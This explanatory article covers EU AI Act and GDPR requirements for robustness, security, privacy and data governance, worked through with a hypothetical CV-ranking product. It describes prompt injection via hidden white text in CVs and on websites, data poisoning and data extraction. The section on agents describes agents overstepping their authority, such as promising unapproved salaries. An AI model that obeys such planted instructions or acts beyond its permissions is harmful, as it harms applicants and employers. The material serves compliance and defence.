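# Technical robustness, security, privacy and data governance as requirements for trustworthy AI

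## Where do these requirements come from, and whom do they bind?

Technical robustness, security, privacy and data governance are properties that European policymakers expect of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before people rely on it. A robust system still behaves acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change, and a secure one withstands people who try to make it fail. Privacy concerns how the system handles information about people and what it reveals about them. Data governance means the rules and records that control how an organisation obtains, checks, uses, keeps and deletes data. An expert group included all four in voluntary guidelines in 2019. European Union law now largely requires them, through the AI Act of 2024 and the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027.

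A hypothetical firm sells software for ranking job applicants. An employer uploads a vacancy and several hundred CVs, and the software puts the CVs in order. The firm trained it on ten years of its customers' hiring decisions.

Suppose applicants start to arrive from a country whose school certificates hardly appear in those records. Their scores become less accurate, perhaps without anyone noticing. The data the model receives in use now differs from the data it was built on, which engineers call distribution shift. Coping with it is a matter of robustness. An applicant might also add white text to a white page, asking for the top score. No recruiter sees the text, but a language model that reads the file may follow it as an instruction. This is prompt injection, a security problem. The software might also reproduce a former applicant's address or health details from a CV in its training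 data, which is a failure of privacy. Finally, the records may not suit the task. If they show whom managers picked for sales jobs, they are a poor basis for ranking nurses, and using them that way is a failure of data governance.

### The 2019 Guidelines and the self-assessment list

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 as an independent body. In December of that year the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed ten requirements, with robustness, safety, respect for privacy and data governance as separate entries. More than 500 comments followed. The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, and it has seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises:

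- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed choices and step in
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, including explanations suited to whoever receives them
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, with a route to redress when something goes wrong

The four entries from the draft had become two.

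PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection, divides technical robustness and safety into four components. Resilience to attack and security would cover the applicant's white text. A fallback plan and general safety would cover what recruiters do when the software stops working. Accuracy concerns whether the ranking is right. Reliability and reproducibility concern whether the software works across the range of CVs that employers receive, and whether it ranks the same CVs in the same order under the same conditions. Privacy and data governance has three parts: privacy and data protection, the quality and integrity of the data, and legitimate access to the data, meaning who may open the CVs and for what purpose.

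In the Guidelines, "robust" is also the name of one of the three components of trustworthy AI as a whole (lawful, ethical and robust), and in that sense it includes the system's social environment. Engineers and the AI Act use the word more narrowly.

The Guidelines were not binding. To make them usable, the High-Level Expert Group on AI attached a list of questions, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019. Over 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and the group interviewed fifty companies in depth. The result was the group's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), dated 17 July.

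ALTAI is a questionnaire that an organisation fills in about its own system, preferably with developers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff working together. Before starting, the organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which includes questions about compliance with the GDPR. The security questions cover possible entry points for an attack, such as corruption of the training data (data poisoning) or inputs crafted to produce a wrong classification (model evasion). They also cover whether anyone has tried to break into the system and how long the provider will supply security updates. The safety questions include whether there is a duplicate or conventional system to fall back on, and whether there is a mechanism for deciding when a change to the system merits a new review.

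ALTAI gives the CV-ranking firm a decent list of things to think about, but it is weak as evidence. Most questions begin with "did you" and the list sets no thresholds, so a firm can truthfully answer that it tested for attacks after one afternoon's work or six months of it. ALTAI carries a disclaimer that it does not guarantee that an assessed system meets the seven requirements. Some definitions are also loose. For example, ALTAI defines "model inversion" as inferring a model's parameters, whereas security researchers normally use the term for reconstructing a model's training data.

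### From guidelines to binding articles

The Commission proposed an AI regulation in 2021. After three years of negotiation, the EU's legislators signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and it was published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July (European Sources Online). The Act refers explicitly to the Guidelines in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles and impose no duties. *Recital 7* (European Commission) says the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the seven principles again as non-binding.

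Most of the requirement for technical robustness and safety went into Article 15 of the Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while general safety falls more under the Act's provisions on risk management. The Act separates data governance from privacy. Data governance became Article 10, which covers the data sets that developers use for training, validation and testing. Privacy has no article of its own among the requirements for high-risk systems because the EU already had a law for it. Article 2(7) keeps data protection law in force alongside the new rules, with two exceptions. One lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions to find and correct bias. The other concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out systems under an authority's supervision.

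| Failure of the CV-ranking system | Heading in the 2019 Guidelines | Main source of binding duties |
|---|---|---|
| Scores become less accurate on an unfamiliar kind of CV | Technical robustness and safety (accuracy, reliability) | AI Act, Article 15 |
| An applicant's hidden text changes the ranking | Technical robustness and safety (resilience to attack) | AI Act, Article 15 |
| The software reveals a former applicant's details | Privacy and data governance (privacy and data protection) | GDPR, plus Article 15 if an attacker extracts them |
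| The training records do not suit the task | Privacy and data governance (quality and integrity of data) | AI Act, Article 10, plus the GDPR for personal data |

The GDPR generally applies only where an organisation processes personal data, so a system that predicts wear in a turbine may fall outside it. CVs are personal data, so the firm that ranks them has to satisfy both laws.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

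An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. In the example, it takes the text of a CV and a job description and produces a number. An AI system is the whole product built around one or more models, including the program that extracts text from PDF files, the database, the filters, the screen that shows a recruiter the top twenty names, and the procedure for handling complaints. The high-risk rules apply to systems. This matters for testing because a model can score well in the laboratory while the PDF reader that supplies its text drops the second column of every two-column CV.

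The European Commission's *Article 3* divides responsibility between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. When an employer uses a software firm's recruitment system, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A bank that builds a ranking system for its own recruitment is both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. An employer can also become a provider, for instance by putting its own brand on the software or modifying it substantially.

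Many ranking products now contain a language model from another company. The Act puts these models in a separate category, general-purpose AI models, and gives their suppliers duties. The ranking firm is still the provider of the recruitment system and is responsible for all of it. Under the amended Article 25, the firm must have a written agreement with the supplier that specifies the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

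The GDPR defines different roles and places its main duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The employer will usually be the controller for the applications it receives. The software firm also becomes a controller if it keeps CVs to train a model for its own purposes.

### Why the CV-ranking system is high-risk

Articles 10 and 15 of the Act apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A system is also high-risk if it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include education, credit scoring and employment.

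Annex III clearly covers recruitment. It includes AI used to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as quoted in the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted*. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and the Commission's *Employment* adds automated job matching and ranking tools. Other office software is less clear-cut, but the lawyers at Ropes & Gray think that tools for tasks such as drafting job adverts and annual reviews generally fall outside Annex III.

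Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or only improve work that a person has already finished. The ranking firm will find it hard to use this exemption. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *High-risk AI systems* that an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and profiling includes automated evaluation of how someone is likely to perform at work. A program that scores people from their CVs does that almost by definition. Having a recruiter approve each result does not help much, because human involvement alone does not change the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains. Another law firm's analysis, Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, warns that a US or UK company may fall directly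 under the rules if it uses such a tool to assess candidates in the EU.

### What a harmonised standard adds

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but no article sets an accuracy figure for CV ranking or any other use. EU product law has worked this way for decades. Legislators write the essential requirements, and technical bodies write standards that describe how to meet them.

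A harmonised standard is one that European standards organisations draw up at the Commission's request. Once its reference is in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Following a standard on quality management therefore gives the ranking firm no presumption that its system resists hidden text. Standards are voluntary, and a firm may show compliance by other means, but it then has to make the whole case itself.

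Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. In some cases this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the purpose. Among Annex III systems, this currently applies only to biometric ones, so the CV-ranking firm assesses itself.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the standards and many of the national authorities were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date. It is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Secondary accounts differ on when it was adopted. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),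 a briefing by its research service, gives 29 May 2026, but Parliament passed its resolution on the text only on 16 June, as the Council of the European Union's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including CV ranking, and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products such as medical devices. Machinery is no longer under the main Annex I regime, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

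The Act treats systems already on the market more leniently, and for recruitment software this could matter more than the dates. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawful sale before that date also covers later units of the same type and model. If the ranking firm first sold its product in 2025 and keeps the design unchanged, it could still sign up customers in 2029 without having to meet Articles 10 and 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

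It is less clear what happens when the firm retrains its model each year on new CVs. Recital 177 of the Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The definition of that term depends on what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, but a product from 2025 never had that assessment. The GDPR has no such exemption and already applies to the firm's handling of CVs.

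### The voluntary American counterpart

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

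The NIST framework covers most of the European list under other names. NIST treats accuracy and robustness as part of being valid and reliable, which it regards as the base for the other characteristics, and it separates security from safety. It doesn't list data governance as a characteristic, but discusses the quality and origin of data elsewhere in the framework. The larger difference is legal, because organisations adopt the NIST framework by choice. A US firm that has followed it closely may have much of the testing and paperwork it needs to sell CV-ranking software in Europe, but following the framework gives it no presumption of conformity.

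## What does the EU AI Act mean by accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity?

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, and to stay that way. The Act defines neither accuracy nor robustness, but in Article 15 robustness covers accidents, such as a garbled file, and cybersecurity covers deliberate interference.

Companies already have a commercial reason to sell software that works. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces the reason for regulating to the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The Commission accepted that most firms would sell working software without being required to, but wanted binding requirements so that substandard firms would have to improve.

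### What level is appropriate?

The first paragraph of *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and two earlier articles set out how to determine that level. Under *Article 8*, compliance depends on the system's intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *Article 9* requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate through design, and tell deployers what they need to know. The residual risk after these steps must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it chose in advance.

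The system ranks CVs from strangers who all want a high score, so the firm should expect some of them to hide instructions in white text. Comparing the text in the file with the text visible on the page is easy, and a firm that left out such a check would struggle to call its product state of the art. A clever instruction in ordinary black text is harder to catch. The firm might therefore limit how much any one passage can change a score, and warn recruiters about the trick. It then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

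It is less clear how much money the firm must spend on reducing a risk before it may stop. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, borrows the test of "as low as reasonably practicable" from safety engineering, under which a firm keeps reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is a sensible reading, but the phrase does not appear in the Act, and the Act's own term, "technically feasible", makes no allowance for cost. The best support for the test is probably Article 9(4), which calls for an appropriate balance between the requirements. Teichmann also points out that the standard rises over time, because once competitors have solved a problem, a firm that still has it can no longer call the residual risk acceptable. Some risks, such as bias that amounts to systematic discrimination, are unlikely to be acceptable however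 much it would cost to reduce them.

For now, the ranking firm would set its own thresholds and judge its own residual risk. The Commission is supposed to issue guidelines on applying Article 15, but the draft guidelines it published in May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that more guidelines will follow to help firms comply.

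### Which accuracy?

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Nolte and colleagues interpret this to mean that the provider chooses the metric. They add that this choice also affects robustness, because researchers usually measure robustness as a drop in accuracy. Researchers test a model on ordinary data and then on altered or unfamiliar data, and a smaller drop means the model is more robust.

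Suppose the ranking firm tests its system on two sets of 1,000 CVs, one from familiar school systems and one with unfamiliar certificates. Experienced recruiters have judged 100 applicants in each set suitable, and the employer will invite everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. In the familiar set, 80 suitable and 20 unsuitable applicants score above it. In the unfamiliar set, 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable applicants do.

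| Metric | Familiar CVs | Unfamiliar CVs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all 1,000 decisions that are right) | 96% | 93% | 3 points |
| Precision (share of invited applicants who are suitable) | 80% | 80% | none |
| Recall (share of suitable applicants who get an invitation) | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) | 80% | 53% | 27 points |

The firm could truthfully report that accuracy fell by only three points, or that precision did not fall at all, even though a suitable applicant's chance of an invitation has halved. Accuracy stays high because 900 of the 1,000 applicants are unsuitable and the system correctly rejects nearly all of them. A program that rejected everybody would be 90% accurate on both sets and so appear perfectly robust.

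Averages can also hide the problem. If one applicant in twenty has an unfamiliar certificate, recall over the whole pool falls only from 80% to 78%. Annex IV of the Act, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, calls for accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, as well as an overall figure. It doesn't specify which metric to use. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", where a provider picks whichever metric makes its product look best, and they want standards to specify how to choose the metric. For a system that screens people out, recall for each group seems a reasonable minimum.

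### Consistent over the lifecycle

A high-risk system must also perform "consistently" throughout its "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring consistency by variance, meaning how far a score strays from its average over time. If the ranking system's recall over four months is 80, 80, 79 and 81%, its variance is low. If it is 95, 65, 90 and 70%, the average is the same but the variance is high, and an applicant's chances depend heavily on the month. Some variation is unavoidable, and nobody has said how much is too much. Low variance also doesn't mean that a system performs well, since a system with a recall of 40% every month has no variance at all.

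"Lifecycle" could mean the years in which customers use the system, or everything from the first design to the day the firm withdraws it. Elsewhere the Act uses "lifetime", and it's unclear whether the drafters meant something different. The broad reading would apply the requirements to half-built prototypes, which can't be expected to meet them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. Nolte and colleagues think "lifecycle" might still mean that a provider should consider robustness during design instead of waiting to check it until just before launch.

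### Errors, faults and feedback loops

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings, particularly those caused by its interactions with people or other systems. The provider must take both technical and organisational measures. For the ranking firm, an organisational measure could be training its support staff to recognise a failing file reader.

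Most robustness research tests models, but Article 15 applies to systems. Suppose the PDF reader reads 95% of CVs correctly, and the model decides correctly on 96% of those. The system then gets about 91% right, plus any garbled CVs on which the model happens to decide correctly. Nolte and colleagues conclude that Article 15 requires a provider to assess each component separately and then combine the results. Component tests help find the cause of a failure. But they can miss faults that appear only when the parts work together, and Article 9(6) requires the provider to test the system, so the firm should also run real CVs through the finished product.

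The article mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. The firm could keep a second PDF reader, or show recruiters an unranked list when the ranking fails. Redundancy works best against failures that somebody notices. If two models were trained on the same ten years of hiring records, both will probably undervalue the same certificates without triggering an alert.

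The last part of paragraph 4 covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Employers hire people from the top of the firm's list, and those people's careers become new training data. Nobody finds out how the applicants at the bottom would have done. If the model wrongly marks down career changers, few of them get hired, and the new data do little to correct the error. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, but the rule covers only systems that "continue to learn" after release.

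Nolte and colleagues take this to mean online learning, where a model keeps updating itself as data arrive. A model that never changes can still suffer from a feedback loop, for example if applicants learn what kind of writing the software scores highly and all begin to write that way. The specific rule does not cover such a model, but the provider may still have to deal with the loop, because paragraph 1 requires the system to stay accurate over time. A firm that retrains its model once a year and ships a new version falls between these two cases. The loop through its hiring data is the same as in online learning, only slower, so it would be prudent to treat it the same way.

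### The listed attacks

Under paragraph 5, a system must be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to several problems specific to AI:

- data poisoning, such as slipping false hiring records into the training data
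- model poisoning, such as tampering with a language model that the firm downloads and builds on
- adversarial examples, the inputs used in model evasion, such as the CV with white text
- confidentiality attacks, such as questioning the system until it reveals a former applicant's details
- "model flaws"

The term "model flaws" has no settled meaning in machine learning and, unlike the other items, does not describe a kind of attack. It could cover ordinary programming errors, but Nolte and colleagues prefer to limit it to flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI, because the term appears in a paragraph about security.

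They also propose a test: a weakness is specific to AI if it would disappear when the model was replaced with fixed rules written by people. The result for white text depends on what it contains. A hidden instruction to award the top score would have no effect on a program that counts keywords, so that weakness is specific to AI. Fifty hidden repetitions of "project management" would also inflate the keyword counter's score, so that weakness is not. The firm has to deal with both, because the general duty in paragraph 5 covers any system vulnerability.

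Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures. It's uncertain whether this omission frees providers from, for example, controlling which employees can change the model. The uncertainty hardly matters for the ranking firm, because the GDPR separately requires organisational security measures for personal data.

### Accident or attack?

The same fault can fall under either paragraph. A CV template might contain white placeholder text that an applicant never noticed. If the text distorts the ranking, that is a robustness failure under paragraph 4. If another applicant adds the same words deliberately, it is a cybersecurity matter under paragraph 5, although one check would fix both problems.

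The 2019 Guidelines did not make this distinction, and Nolte and colleagues show that the Commission's 2020 White Paper still grouped resistance to attack with robustness and accuracy. The Commission moved resistance to attack to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal for the Act. Recital 27 still treats it as part of robustness, as do engineers, who call resistance to hostile inputs "adversarial robustness".

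The split also fits badly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat to include any event that could damage or disrupt information systems or harm their users, whether or not anybody intended it. The mismatch matters because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, offers a similar route, which the EU reaffirmed in the recitals to the Digital Omnibus. A firm's certificate could therefore cover both accidental and deliberate failures but formally count as evidence only for the deliberate ones.

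Nolte and colleagues think that the two paragraphs also set slightly different standards. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, which suggests a stricter duty for robustness. The reason they offer is that accidental failures are mostly within the provider's control, while attackers keep inventing new methods.

The difference may be smaller than that. "As possible" can also be read as a concession that a system will sometimes fail, which "shall be resilient" alone does not make. Teichmann reads the similar phrase "as far as possible", in the rule on feedback loops, as a limit set by what is reasonable. The next sentence of paragraph 5 softens the security duty by calling for solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Articles 8 and 9 then apply to both accidents and attacks, so the firm must reduce a foreseeable risk of hidden text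 as far as is technically feasible, just as it must for misread certificates.

The argument about control is also unconvincing for CV ranking. Although the firm can't choose which countries applicants come from, it does decide whether its software reads white text on a white page. A provider would be unwise to spend less on security because of this difference in wording.

### General-purpose models under Article 55

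Article 15 applies to the ranking firm's finished system, but not to a general-purpose model that the firm builds into it. If that model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its supplier has duties under Article 55 instead. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before Article 15 will apply to recruitment systems.

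The supplier must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* sets out, the supplier must also report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* says this protection should take account of theft, unauthorised release and ways around the model's safety measures. The emphasis is on preventing unauthorised people from obtaining the model, whereas Article 15 is mainly about how a finished system behaves. The recital also mentions accidental leaks, so Article 15's distinction between accidents and attacks doesn't apply here.

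It's debatable whether "adequate" demands less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. Nolte and colleagues point out that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both, which makes a deliberate difference unlikely.

A more important gap is that Article 55 contains no robustness requirement. As Nolte and colleagues read it, the supplier doesn't have to make the model cope with noisy or unfamiliar data. That is true of ordinary errors, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) includes unreliable performance among the risks that suppliers must manage when it is serious enough to count as systemic, for instance when a model escapes effective human control. Misreading an unfamiliar school certificate will rarely be that serious. The ranking firm therefore can't assume that the supplier has tested for such errors, and has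 to test for them itself.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision. Suppose the ranking firm adds one that looks up applicants online, emails them questions and books interviews. The agent evaluates candidates, so it is clearly high-risk.

A general-purpose assistant that an employer uses for recruitment is a harder case. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible. If the provider excludes recruitment and the employer adapts the assistant for it anyway, the employer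 becomes the provider and must meet the requirements of Article 15.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy and consistency are poor measures for agents. The firm can compare a ranking with the judgement of experienced recruiters, but there is no single right way to handle an email exchange with a nervous applicant. Consistency has the same weakness, since it usually measures how much accuracy or robustness varies. They cite an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. The failure came from decisions made over a month, so a test of single answers could easily have missed it.

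Robustness fits agents better, because it concerns whether behaviour holds up as conditions change. Gardhouse and colleagues find Article 15's version too narrow because it focuses on technical faults, backups and biased feedback. But the text is broader than that, since backups are only one option and paragraph 4 expressly covers errors that arise from interaction with people and other systems. The harder problem is practical, because nobody can test every conversation an agent might have.

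The list of attacks raises similar questions. An applicant could put a hidden instruction on a personal website, telling any agent that reads it to forward the other applicants' CVs. The list does not name prompt injection, but the instruction is arguably an adversarial example, and in any case the general duty in paragraph 5 covers attempts to alter a system's use. It is less clear whether an applicant who talks the agent into an interview, as the employees talked Claude into discounts, is attacking the system or using a kind of persuasion that human recruiters also meet.

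An agent can also cause harm without any outsider involved, by pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended. If told to fill vacancies quickly, the recruitment agent might promise salaries that the employer never approved, and each message could look harmless by itself. Article 9 is better suited to this problem, since it requires continuous risk management and covers foreseeable misuse. But it applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving information, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it covers behaviour that emerges only in use.

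Permissions are part of the design, though. If the agent can't send an offer without a recruiter's approval, a promise the firm didn't predict does much less damage. The employer makes some of these choices, such as which mailboxes and databases to connect. The Act requires relatively little of the employer here. The employer must follow the firm's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs, so the firm would do well to state in those instructions what the agent should never have access to.

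## How is robustness to ordinary errors and changing conditions tested?

A robustness test compares how a system performs under ordinary conditions with how it performs after something has changed. The claim "our software is robust" is too vague to test. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, distinguish the aspect of performance that must stay stable (robustness of what) from the changes the system must withstand (robustness to what). Specifying both, along with a pass mark, produces a robustness claim, which Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define as an assertion that a particular system keeps a stated behaviour under stated conditions, to a stated criterion.

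The ranking firm might claim that its software loses at most five points of accuracy on CVs from a new country. Even if a test confirmed this, the firm would not know how the software handles scanned CVs or a broken PDF reader. It would also need separate tests for deliberate manipulation, because an attacker looks for the worst case rather than a typical one.

### What goes wrong

Noise is variation that carries no meaning, such as a typo or a smudge on a scanned page. A language model splits text into fragments before processing it, and a misspelt word such as "acountant" may become several fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data. The model then has less evidence of the intended word than a human reader, who barely notices the mistake.

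Distribution shift harms a model's performance when the relations it learned in training no longer hold. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a learned relation carries over to new data if it is stable, for example because it reflects a physical mechanism. Otherwise performance can fall quickly once conditions differ from those in training. Few relations in hiring are that stable. Good grades from a certain school, for instance, may predict success in the firm's records only because local employers happened to favour that school.

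A shift can change the inputs, as when more applicants hold unfamiliar certificates. It can also change the right answers, as when an employer that once wanted fast typists stops caring about typing. Engineers call it drift when a shift builds up after release.

A component failure starts outside the model. For example, an update to the PDF reader might drop all employment dates. The model would still score every CV, but it would score experienced applicants as if they had never held a job.

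A feedback loop, such as the one through the firm's hiring records, distorts test data as well as training data. A test that uses only people employers hired will miss most of the good applicants the software ranked low.

### Measuring a drop

The simplest measure of robustness is the difference in accuracy between reference data and changed data. Suppose recruiters have judged 1,000 ordinary CVs and 1,000 from a new country, and the system agrees with them on 92% of the ordinary CVs and 84% of the new-country CVs. The drop is 8 points, but another 2,000 CVs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error of the difference is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000), or about 1.44 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the drop is probably between 5.2 and 10.8 points.

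The firm's claim of a drop of at most five points therefore fails. If it had claimed at most ten, the measured drop would be within the limit, but the test could not confirm the claim because the interval reaches 10.8. With 4,000 CVs in each set and the same accuracy, the interval would shrink to between 6.6 and 9.4 points, and the ten-point claim would hold.

Detecting rare failures requires large tests. Suppose the firm feeds 300 CVs through its PDF reader and all 300 come out intact. If the reader really failed on 1% of CVs, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of passing this test. So the test can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean 500 damaged CVs a year for an employer with 50,000 annual applicants. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent and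 typical of real use, so 300 CVs built on the same template count as far fewer than 300 trials.

Worst-group accuracy is a system's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. It reveals problems that an average hides, but only if the groups are large enough. If a system is 90% accurate for everyone and a firm tests it on 20 groups of 50 people, the lowest group accuracy will typically be in the low 80s by chance alone.

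A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups cases into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Suppose the model is 95% confident about 800 of the new country's CVs but right on 88% of them, and 80% confident about the other 200 but right on 68%. The error is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 12, or 8 percentage points. The model's average confidence is 92%, which would have matched its accuracy on ordinary CVs, so a recruiter can't tell from its confidence that anything has changed.

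*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on French text with typos and other surface changes. The larger models kept more of their accuracy under heavy noise, but the probabilities they attached to their answers were not consistently better than those of the smaller models.

### Detecting drift without knowing the right answers

All these measures depend on knowing the right answer. In recruitment that takes months, so firms also monitor the inputs for changes. Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI) for this. They sort cases into categories, calculate (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) for each category's share of cases, and add up the results.

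Suppose one applicant in twenty had an unfamiliar certificate when the firm tested its product, and now one in five does.

| Certificate | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 80% | −0.15 × ln(0.80 / 0.95) = 0.026 |
| Unfamiliar | 5% | 20% | 0.15 × ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 0.208 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.234 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is harmless and one above 0.25 calls for action, so 0.234 is a strong warning. But PSI measures change in the data, not harm. If accuracy is still 92% for familiar certificates and 84% for the rest, overall accuracy has fallen only from 91.6% to 90.4%. Rankings can also become wrong while PSI stays at zero, for example if an employer changes its criteria for a good salesperson but the CVs stay the same.

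### From blurred photographs to faulty tools

A corruption benchmark applies standard kinds of damage to a test set whose answers are known. Most follow ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They copied test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to test image classifiers, and applied 15 kinds of damage to the copies, including blur, snow and compression, at five strengths each. For each kind of damage, they divided a classifier's error by that of an older classifier, so that the hardest kinds would not dominate the average.

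Since the same item appears with and without damage, a tester can count the answers that change. Suppose typos in 1,000 CVs turn 90 correct decisions into wrong ones and 10 wrong decisions into correct ones. Accuracy again falls by 8 points, but the typos change the result for 100 applicants. The pairing also narrows the 95% interval for the drop, to between about 6.1 and 9.9 points.

Language models are tested with typos, odd formatting and rewording. *perturber* (2026), which offers 68 such changes as a ready-made service, cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues in which changes that preserved meaning reduced models' accuracy by up to 12%. In 63% of cases, a single kind of change reversed the order of two models, so a firm that picks its model from a leaderboard could easily pick the more fragile one. *perturber* also points out that research groups usually write their own versions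 of each change, which makes robustness figures from different studies hard to compare.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, at 72%, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many percentage points as they lowered that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing capital letters did no measurable harm. The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so small differences between models mean little, though the ninefold difference is harder to dismiss.

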